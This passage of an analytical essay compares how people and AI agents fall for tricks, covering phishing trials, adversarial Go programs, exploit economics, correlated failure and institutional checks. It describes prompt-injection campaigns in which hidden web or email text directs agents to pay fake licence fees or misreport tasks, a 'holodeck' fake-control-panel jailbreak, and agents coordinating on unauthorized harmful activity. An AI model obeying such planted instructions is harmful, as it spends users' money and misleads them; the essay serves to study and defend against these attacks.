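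In the first month 9.7 percent of employees failed, and by the eighth month 56 percent had failed at least once. Across all the emails, people clicked 12.7 percent of the time. Each employee received seven or eight emails on average, so if the attempts were independent, about 64 percent would fail at least once. The actual figure is somewhat lower, as with the AI agents, probably because some people are more careful than others. A click is a much smaller mistake than sending money or handing over a password, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for prompt injection. But they show that a person who resists one attempt may well fall for a later one.

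The click rate depended heavily on the lure. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker could send different lures to different employees and keep whichever worked best. This search would involve far fewer attempts than the attack on KataGo, but it would get around the limit of a few attempts per person.

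The trial also tested whether people learn from their mistakes. Employees in four groups saw a training page as soon as they clicked, while those in a fifth saw an ordinary error message that did not reveal the test. The trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower. Training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the vacation-policy email: 31.0 percent of the untrained group did, compared with between 29.9 and 32.0 percent of each trained group. How recently someone had taken the organisation's compulsory annual security course did not seem to matter either.

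This may understate what people can learn. The average includes everyone in the trained groups, even people who had never clicked and so had never seen the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. Among those who received interactive lessons, people who had completed one had 19 percent lower odds of failing later. Ho and colleagues think the lessons may have helped, but people who finish a security lesson may also be more careful to begin with. Still, the average result fits with a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees that Ho and colleagues cite, in which Lain and colleagues found that this kind of training did not help and may have done some harm.

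The trial shows that being fooled once, and being told so, gives people little protection against a new version of the trick. It does not refute the claim that people rarely fall for exactly the same trick twice, because most employees got a different lure each month. It also did not measure how well colleagues warn each other, which is one of the main ways a trick stops working on a whole profession.

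### Defending Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting some of the program's training games from positions based on the circular-group attack. These games made up 0.08 percent of the total at first and a few tenths of a percent later. The retrained program reliably beat the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the defended program. One beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from that attack to the training in February 2024, but another adversary, which builds a larger and more elongated ring, won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version. KataGo used 65,536 visits per move in those games, sixteen times as many as when it lost 97.3 percent of games to the original adversary. The training therefore made the program harder to exploit but did not remove the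 weakness.

Another adversary found a completely different trick. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones to set up a capture of one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that capture. This lets the adversary rescue a group that would otherwise have been captured. The adversary won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is still a superhuman setting, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

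Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds so that the defender would see many versions of the attack. With a modest amount of search, the final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The team then trained a new adversary that had never played any of the intermediate defenders, using less than 5 percent as much computation as they had used to train the defender. The new adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits with another kind of ring.

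The hospital employees and the Go programs both had trouble applying what they had learned to new cases, but the employees' new cases differed much more from the old ones. An email about vacation days has little in common with one about a password, and a good forgery may contain few clues. The new rings differed from the old ones mainly in size and the stones inside them, and Tseng and colleagues say that people find all of them easy to handle. KataGo failed to learn the defence from a large number of examples, although a novice can learn it from a short explanation. This is further evidence against the diagnostic version of the argument, because it suggests that KataGo still lacked the general idea even after its developer had trained it specifically on the problem.

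### One repair for every copy

Once somebody finds a repair that works, AI systems have a big advantage over people because the repair can be copied. The retrained KataGo resists the original adversary for everyone who downloads it, including people who have never heard of the attack. A hospital has to teach each employee separately, and many employees close the training page.

A single update, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, cut Shade's success rate in coding tasks from 7.03 to 0.56 percent of attempts. Some of that drop could be because Shade had practised on earlier models and its methods were out of date. But the rate fell just as far with a graphical interface, from 7.14 to 0.54 percent, where Shade had trained directly on the test scenarios. Both rates fell by a factor of more than twelve, and no phishing course has come close to reducing people's errors by that much.

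The advantage depends on the developer learning about the exploit and on users installing the fix. A criminal who finds a reliable injection has good reason to keep it secret, and the agent will not remember the attack or report it. Hunt, by contrast, knew at once that he had been phished and soon published an account.

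## Scale and speed: what one working exploit is worth

An attacker can try one exploit on every user of an AI system until the developer sends one repair to all of them. A con artist usually has to work on each victim separately. We can infer little about skill from this difference, so it barely affects the diagnostic version of the human-exploitability argument. It matters for the other two because it affects how much damage a single weakness can do.

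### What it costs to con someone

The average profit from attacking one person is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of the attack. For many cons, the main cost is labour. The fake police officer who phoned restaurants, for example, had to persuade each manager himself.

To take some invented figures, suppose a con costs $200 in labour per target and has a 5 percent chance of bringing in $2,000. It brings in $100 on average, so the con artist loses $100 per target. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives a general condition for when it pays to attack everyone. If a fraction d of people would eventually pay, each of them yields a net gain G, and each attempt on anyone else wastes an amount C, then attacking everyone is profitable only if

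d > C / (G + C)

In the example, G is $1,800 and C is $200, so the con breaks even only if at least one target in ten pays.

Herley's answer to the question in the title is that a scammer can improve the odds by getting the wrong people to drop out early. On one website that catalogues scam emails, 51 percent of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and 34 percent named another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with exactly this fraud, so such an absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible. This helps the scammer because the first email costs almost nothing to send, while anyone who replies and later backs out has taken a lot of work for no return. Herley thinks a more plausible story would attract more replies, including more from potential victims, but earn less. In the invented example, if the story left a group in which 15 percent would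 pay, the con would go from losing $100 per target to making $100.

In Herley's model, variety also protects people. In one example, the most profitable strategy is to attack 34 percent of those who would fall for a trick. If the same number of vulnerable people are split into 20 equal groups, each susceptible to a different trick, the best strategy reaches only about 2 percent of them. Everyone could even be vulnerable to something while fewer than 1 percent are worth attacking. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it earned.

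Even if every human expert is exploitable in principle, most may still be safe in practice because attackers can't easily find out which trick works on whom. This is a theoretical result, and Herley considers the published estimates of what attackers earn little better than speculation. But it weakens the inference from "people are exploitable too" to "people are at similar risk".

### Break once, run everywhere

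Security engineers use the phrase "break once, run everywhere" for an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat on every copy of a product. *Proteus* (Anckaert, Jakubowski and Venkatesan, 2006) describes this problem in software piracy and proposes giving each user a different version of a program, so that an attack on one would fail on the rest. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) gives the example of hotel locks. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a flaw in an electronic lock may be able to make a card that opens every door in the building. They can also publish the method, so that people without their skill can use it.

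An automated exploit for a widely used AI agent has similar economics. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the exploit costs $10,000 to find and one cent per use, and that each use has a 1 percent chance of bringing in $500. Each use then earns $4.99 on average, so the attacker breaks even after about 2,000 targets and makes almost $5 million from a million. The con was five times as likely to succeed and brought in four times as much when it did, but it lost money on average.

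An exploit can therefore be profitable even if its success rate is low. Suppose it worked only 0.2 percent of the time, the rate for single attempts on Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's newer benchmark. The attacker would need about 10,000 targets to break even instead of 2,000, which isn't many if millions of people use the agent. Once the attacker has paid for the search, each further use is worthwhile as long as the exploit works on more than one target in 50,000.

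Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) calls attacks like this "scalable", meaning their cost hardly depends on how many people the attacker targets. Herley told Threatpost in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* that when rewards grow faster than costs, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

The example leaves out some difficulties attackers face. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to get agents to visit it. Companies set up the same model with different tools and instructions, so an exploit that works in one product may fail in another. And stealing something is often easier than turning it into cash. Criminals who steal bank passwords, for instance, have to recruit people to move the money. An agent with access to a payment account removes part of that last difficulty, because it can send the money itself.

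### How fast the damage adds up

Speed is a separate issue from scale. If damage accumulates steadily, the total loss is its rate multiplied by the time until someone stops it. A single machine that nobody stops can therefore do as much harm as many machines that someone stops quickly.

On August 1, 2012, automated mistakes at the brokerage Knight Capital happened faster than the people in charge could respond. The cause was a software fault, not an exploit. The case is well documented, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

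Knight had installed new code in the program that sent its orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to switch it on. The function was meant to stop trading once it filled a customer's order. However, in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The company was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them.

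That averages roughly 1,500 trades a second and $10 million a minute. A confused human trader can also lose a fortune, but can't make mistaken trades that fast.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not stop the trading. The account had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed that limit in about a second. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

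AI agents that browse the web act much more slowly than Knight's program did, but many copies can run at the same time. If the invented exploit reached 1,000 agents an hour, the attacker would break even in about two hours. Whether the attack made money would depend on how soon the developer noticed it. A fast response helps much less when the first action is disastrous, such as sending someone's savings to a stranger.

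### Attacks on AI agents in 2026

Attackers have begun to plant exploits for AI agents on real websites and in real emails, but there is much less evidence that these exploits have made them money.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the trade press covered in July 2026, describes two campaigns that the security company found. One site posed as documentation for a software library. Its creators filled it with search keywords so that coding agents would find it, and used text hidden from human visitors to instruct the agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly to fix an error. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text meant to make AI systems recommend it as the real one.

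Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 language models without putting real money at risk. Four models paid for the fake licence: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate in some versions of the test. No model judged the fake site legitimate when it also had the real one to compare.

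These tests show that the attack can work, but not that anyone lost money to it. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the licence fee, and Zscaler suggested that they might have come from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person rather than an agent.

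Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. Mascellino's Infosecurity Magazine report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), made clear that the results came from Zscaler's own sandboxed tests. But the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns and classifies the harm as realized. Zscaler's account supports neither claim, though Zscaler may have contributed to the mistake by describing its test results as "measurable real-world impact".

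In October, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The email carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarized the inbox. If the person ignored the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text that told the assistant to add a fake task to its summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details. Mascellino gives no figure for losses, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

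The public evidence so far shows attackers trying these methods, and some models falling for them under test conditions. At $3 per payment, an attacker who spent $10,000 would have to collect more than 3,300 payments to recover it, though hiding a few lines of text on a web page probably costs far less.

### Fraud against people is getting cheaper too

Defenders of AI systems can reply that this comparison is out of date, because criminals already attack people on a massive scale. Sending a million phishing emails costs little more than sending a thousand. At UC San Diego Health, almost a third of recipients clicked on the vacation-policy email, even though it wasn't tailored to them. One victim can also give an attacker enormous reach, as Josh Junon did through his software packages.

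AI also reduces the labour that used to limit more elaborate cons. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) demonstrates what an attacker could do after breaking into an employee's email account. The attackers avoid reading through months of messages by asking Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, about the organisation's structure and the employee's current conversations. They then use it to draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style. KBI.Media's *AI and Phishing-as-a-Service Drive Increase in Email Attacks, Barracuda Reports* (2026) reports that Barracuda said in May 2026 that AI and ready-made phishing services were increasing both the number of email attacks and their success rate. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in making them sound alarming, but it is plausible that both are rising.

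If AI cut the invented con's cost per target from $200 to $2 and the success rate stayed at 5 percent, the con would go from losing $100 per target to earning $98, almost twenty times what the automated exploit earns per use. By Herley's condition, it would break even if one target in a thousand paid, instead of one in ten. Scammers would also have less reason to use an absurd story to put off sceptical people, since talking to them would cost little. Scams might therefore become more convincing as well as more common.

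This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only machines face easy, repeatable attacks. It is weaker support for the claim that AI exploitability is tolerable. If automated fraud makes people easier to exploit than they used to be, "no worse than a human" becomes a weaker standard, and an AI system could meet it without getting any safer. People also differ, so even with automated conversation a fraudster has to find a story that works on each of them, although AI presumably makes that search easier too.

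### Limits, logs and off switches

The other reply is that machines are easier to control than people. An operator can cap an agent's spending, limit how many actions it takes per minute, record everything it does, and shut it down immediately, but no employer can do all of that with accounts staff.

Even a crude spending limit can make an exploit far less profitable. If each agent in the invented example could spend no more than $5 without approval, the exploit would bring in an average of five cents per target instead of $5. Since each attempt costs a cent, the attacker would need 250,000 targets to break even instead of 2,000. Zscaler left out any such limit to measure the greatest possible damage, so its results are weak evidence about a carefully configured agent. A $5 cap would still allow a $3 payment, so each user's loss would be small, but the total could be large if enough agents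 paid.

These controls only help if someone has set them up in advance and is prepared to use them. Knight could in principle have disconnected its system within moments, but the SEC found that it had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning system and no clear guidance for staff on when to do so. Its staff looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. The decision might be even harder for a company whose AI agent has millions of users, because shutting it down would interrupt all their work, possibly over a false alarm.

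Turning off a model also requires control over the computers it runs on. Google can withdraw or restrict a Gemini model that it runs on its own servers. But anyone can download the two Llama models that paid for the fake licence and run them on their own computers, where Meta cannot turn them off.

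## Correlated failure: when every copy has the same weakness

A 1 percent success rate for attackers can mean that each trick fools one worker in a hundred, or that one trick in a hundred fools every worker. The average loss is the same either way, but a trick that fools everyone at once can ruin an organisation that could easily absorb a few scattered mistakes. *Correlated failure* means that several agents fail on the same input more often than they would if their errors were independent. Copies of an AI system are clearly prone to it, but they don't always fail together, and people share many of their mistakes too.

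### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

Suppose a company has a thousand clerks, each with a 1 percent chance of paying a certain forged invoice. If their errors are independent, about 10 will pay it on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The chance that more than 20 clerks pay is less than 0.2 percent.

Now suppose the company uses a thousand identical copies of an AI agent, and a forged invoice has a 1 percent chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none. The company still pays an average of 10 forged invoices per attack. At $1,000 per invoice, an attack on the clerks costs the company about $10,000, which it can treat as a business expense. An attack on the copies costs it nothing 99 times in 100, but $1 million the other time, because every copy pays.

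Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If n workers each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two workers' failures, the standard deviation of the total is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r])

For a thousand workers with a 1 percent failure rate, this gives:

| Correlation between two workers | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
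| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (identical) | 10 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any two workers, more than triples the standard deviation.

The average stays the same only if the attacker has to choose a trick without testing it first. An attacker who privately tries an invoice on one copy of the agent learns what all the other copies will do, whereas watching one clerk pay an invoice reveals nothing about the other clerks if their errors are independent. If the attacker can test a hundred different invoices, each with a 1 percent chance of working, they have a 63 percent chance of finding one that works. They can then send only that one, which raises the company's expected loss from 10 payments to 634.

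### Why a second opinion may add little

Correlation also weakens the checks that are supposed to catch mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge 10 percent of cases and decide by majority vote, so the decision is wrong when at least three of them err. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86 percent. If the reviewers are identical, they all err on the same cases and the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, so four of the five might as well not be there.

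A partly shared weakness also makes the majority much less reliable. Suppose 5 percent of cases fool everyone, and the reviewers' other errors are independent. Each reviewer is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but the majority is wrong 5.1 percent of the time, about six times as often as with fully independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers would hardly help, because no number of them can bring the figure below 5 percent.

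Reviewers can make the same mistakes without communicating. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about using AI to write and check software, gives the standard formula for the chance that both the author and the checker fail. It is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance, which is positive if both tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose each errs on half of the hardest tenth of cases and on 5.6 percent of the rest. Each is wrong 10 percent of the time overall, but both are wrong on the same case 2.8 percent of the time, instead of the 1 percent that independence would give.

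Ghanem argues that separate organisations can still make the same errors. Two companies can meet the usual standards for independent review while relying on the same model. A person who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion isn't fully independent of it either.

### Copies do not always fail together

A language model normally picks each piece of its output at random from likely options, so two copies can respond differently to the same prompt. Companies also set up their agents differently, so an exploit that works on one copy can fail on another.

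In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took a sample of the attacks that had succeeded in a prompt-injection competition run by Gray Swan and ran them again on the same models. Many failed the second time, but at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

Randomness helps less than it may seem to. An attack that works half the time would fool about 500 of a thousand copies, give or take 16. Such attacks would fool about half the copies or none, instead of all or none, which is still nothing like the scattered errors of the independent clerks.

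A vote among copies does not necessarily help either. If a model fails on a certain input 40 percent of the time, a majority of five copies fails on it 32 percent of the time. But if the model fails 60 percent of the time, the majority fails 68 percent of the time. Voting therefore makes a model's occasional mistakes rarer, but it also makes the habitual mistakes that an attacker will look for more frequent.

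Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how independently AI-written programs fail. They had twelve models write several solutions to each of 224 problems, with the usual randomness switched on, and simulated votes among the programs. When all five programs in a vote came from one model, voting achieved 24 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. With programs from at least two models, it achieved 44 percent. Varying the prompt made little difference, even when the team asked for unconventional solutions. Prompts vary less than the settings in which companies use AI agents, but the result suggests that superficial variety doesn't make copies very independent.

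Copies that can communicate may also lead each other astray. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) gives the example of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that nobody had authorized. Few refused, and even with so many agents involved, none put a stop to it. We can't tell from this case what the same agents would have done separately.

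### Attacks that work on many models

An obvious remedy is to have a different company's model do the checking. Gray Swan's competition is the best evidence on how well this might work against attackers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, attackers used a planted email to try to make an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and kept it out of its final message to the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

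To measure how often attacks that work on one model also work on others, the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked much more often on other weak models.

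This suggests that the choice of checker matters a lot. A robust model checking a weak one would probably stop nearly all the attacks developed against the weak model. But if the weak model checks the robust one, an attack that beats the robust model has roughly an even chance, or better, of also beating the checker.

The figures may exaggerate how easily attacks transfer. Participants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it for another, so some attacks had in effect already been selected for generality. The most striking result is also based on only 44 attacks.

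Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks, which work on many models and tasks with only small changes in wording. In the most successful one, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, such as a "holodeck", and presented a fake control panel. One participant submitted all 63 successful versions in the sample, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. That is a wide range for one trick, but the 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of those scenarios and models. The true coverage may be higher, since the sample left out most of the competition's successful attacks.

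### Wrong in the same way

Different models also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed a leaderboard on which 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen at random.

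Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared company and design. A second strong model is therefore less useful as a check than its accuracy suggests, though strong models don't necessarily fail together more often overall, because they make fewer mistakes.

Kim and colleagues showed this directly by having strong models grade the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

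They also simulated 20 employers that each chose a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had picked interviewees at random. But some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and good judges ought to agree about them, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the agreement was a shared mistake.

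### Monoculture and its critics

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The analogy is to a region that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm judges the candidates afresh and may correct the first firm's mistake.

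Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0, and all rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm's does so 60 percent of the time. If both firms use their own rankings, they hire people worth 12.42 in total, on average. Each firm would do better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, but if both switch, the average total falls to 12.36.

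That is a loss of half a percent. Critics have argued that such losses are generally small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm can combine many separate estimates. In its comparisons, such an algorithm did best, a market with diverse algorithms came a close second, and ordinary monoculture was somewhat further behind.

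These arguments are good ones about the average quality of decisions, but they help less against an attacker. A combination of models that everyone uses may be harder to fool than a single model, but it is still one target, and an input that fools it will work against every user. The benefit of combining models also depends on how different they are. Tieman and Markou compared groups of five language models and found that groups chosen for differences in how they produce text gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups, a useful reduction that still leaves most of the errors.

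Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*: the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they compare it with. Two students who both get the hardest exam questions wrong haven't necessarily copied from each other. Likewise, two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is unusually plausible. The three reanalysed data from the leaderboard study, which Garg also worked on. Once they allowed for question difficulty, most of the unexplained correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

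However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models in the data makes a question look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, hard questions seemed to explain almost all the shared errors. When they added more varied models, the OpenAI models looked correlated again. They concluded that nobody can yet tell how much monoculture there is on the leaderboard with the 60 percent figure. They did find some on the other leaderboard, which has a wider range of models, and it seemed to follow developer and model family.

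Someone who relies on a majority vote needn't care why the voters are wrong together, but the reason matters when comparing AI with people. If the voters are wrong because the questions are hard, people would probably get them wrong together too.

### People make the same mistakes too

The thousand independent clerks were a simplification. In the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, people's failures were correlated because some lures worked much better than others. If employees' clicks had been independent and every email equally tempting, about 127 of a thousand recipients would have clicked on a typical email, give or take 11. At the actual click rates, 18 would have clicked on the message about Outlook passwords and 308 on the one about the vacation policy.

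Other human weaknesses are more widely shared. The Müller-Lyer illusion works on most people, although its strength varies. Most of the radiologists missed the same gorilla, and all the candidate masters in the chess experiment missed the same short mate.

The classic evidence comes from software. Some engineers hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers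 ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures, a tenth as many.

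About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't quite true when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced programmer of real-time systems made several of them.

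The study was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of describing their work inaccurately. Shape of Code notes that other experiments also found shared faults, in varying proportions, and that later programmers made fewer errors, perhaps because the 1986 group were students. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently in systems that hardly ever fail.

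### The experiment repeated with AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI agents. They used three programming languages and 23 models from several companies, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million further inputs, when 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had the same geometrical error. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the two circles can differ.

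Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed.

However, more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which its partners could outvote. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, but groups in which at least two members shared the main fault failed on about that many, because voting did not correct it.

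The overlap between individual programs suggests that the agents were less independent than the students. Among programs that had failures and came from different agent systems, 87 of 158 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, so many of the agents made what was in effect the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's table of failures shared between the two universities contains no such pair, though the students did make similar mistakes. The agents failed together about four times as often as chance predicts and the students ten times as often, but these ratios are a poor way to compare the two groups because they depend heavily on how often the individual programs fail.

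A study of forecasting also suggests that AI models are more alike than people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three companies' models to predict the outcomes of 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical for human forecasters. The models are fairly old, though, and the comparison is shaky because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had any particular blind spot. The human figure also comes from earlier research, which may have measured something different.

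Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters' errors on different topics followed much the same pattern as the models'. This would make sense if models learned their biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics, too few to rule out coincidence.

### A difference of degree

On this evidence, correlated failure in people and AI systems differs mostly in degree. Even skilled people who work separately fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. The objection that AI reviewers make correlated errors therefore also applies, though more weakly, to a committee of similar people. Models from different companies seem to have more in common than different people do, but the evidence for this is thin.

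Copies of one model share weaknesses more fully than any group of people does. Even the vacation-policy email left more than two thirds of the hospital's staff unaffected, but an exploit that works every time on one copy will work on every other copy with a similar setup.

Correlation matters little to the diagnostic version of the human-exploitability argument, because copies of any system share its weaknesses, however brilliant or poor the system is. It matters much more to the normative version. An AI system could fall for tricks half as often as the clerks it replaces and still expose the company to a loss that the clerks would almost never cause, because the same trick can work on every copy. "No worse than a human" therefore has to mean no worse than a whole workforce, in the worst case as well as on average.

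## The checks around human experts, and what surrounds AI systems

Most companies use second signatures, audits, appeals and liability to catch or limit their employees' mistakes. Together, these checks are called *institutional error correction*. An AI agent that works without them is less likely to have its mistakes caught or limited than a human expert is, even if it is no more gullible.

The practical version of the human-exploitability argument therefore depends on whether the same checks work on AI systems and whether anyone has put them in place.

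### One forged invoice

Suppose a clerk at a small manufacturer gets an email that seems to come from a regular supplier. According to the email, the supplier has changed banks and wants its $80,000 invoice paid into a new account. The FBI calls this fraud business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about it, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

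The clerk should start by phoning the supplier. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* recommends calling a known, verified number and never one that came with the message. The call works even when the email is convincing, because the thief doesn't control the supplier's phone and the clerk doesn't have to notice anything odd. It fails if the clerk skips it, or if the thief has already got a false number into the company's records.

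A second signature guards against a clerk who skips the call or is working with the thief. Infonaligy, a technology vendor, recommends that no single person both start and approve a wire transfer, and that the second approver check the bank details independently. An approver who only rereads the same email may well make the same mistake as the clerk. Many companies require a second approver for transfers above $5,000 or $10,000, but Infonaligy would require one for any change of payment details.

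A payment limit caps losses without detecting theft. If the clerk can release only $10,000 a day, the company can lose no more than that before somebody else has to get involved. The limit has to apply to the day's total, because a thief could otherwise split one large invoice into several small ones.

An auditor comes too late to stop the payment, but can reveal the fraud by comparing the company's books with the supplier's, which still show the $80,000 as unpaid. An audit can also uncover small thefts that stayed under the limit.

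The company can then try to get the money back. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) tells victims to contact their bank immediately and ask for a recall. In 2025 the FBI team that helps banks freeze stolen money handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and 58 percent of that money was frozen. That rate makes recovery look easier than it is, because the frozen money came from several kinds of fraud yet amounted to less than a quarter of the reported losses from business email compromise alone. In an example from U.S. Bank, the thieves have already moved the money by the time the bank attempts the recall, and the company introduces call-backs for every wire transfer only afterwards.

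One victim's report can also protect the next. In March 2025 the FBI team had a bank freeze an account that thieves had used to steal more than $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. A month later, a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and asked the Oregon bank to confirm the instructions. The Oregon bank then recalled the money.

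Liability determines who bears the losses the company can't recover. Whoever stands to lose that money has a reason to pay for the other checks, though liability doesn't catch anything by itself.

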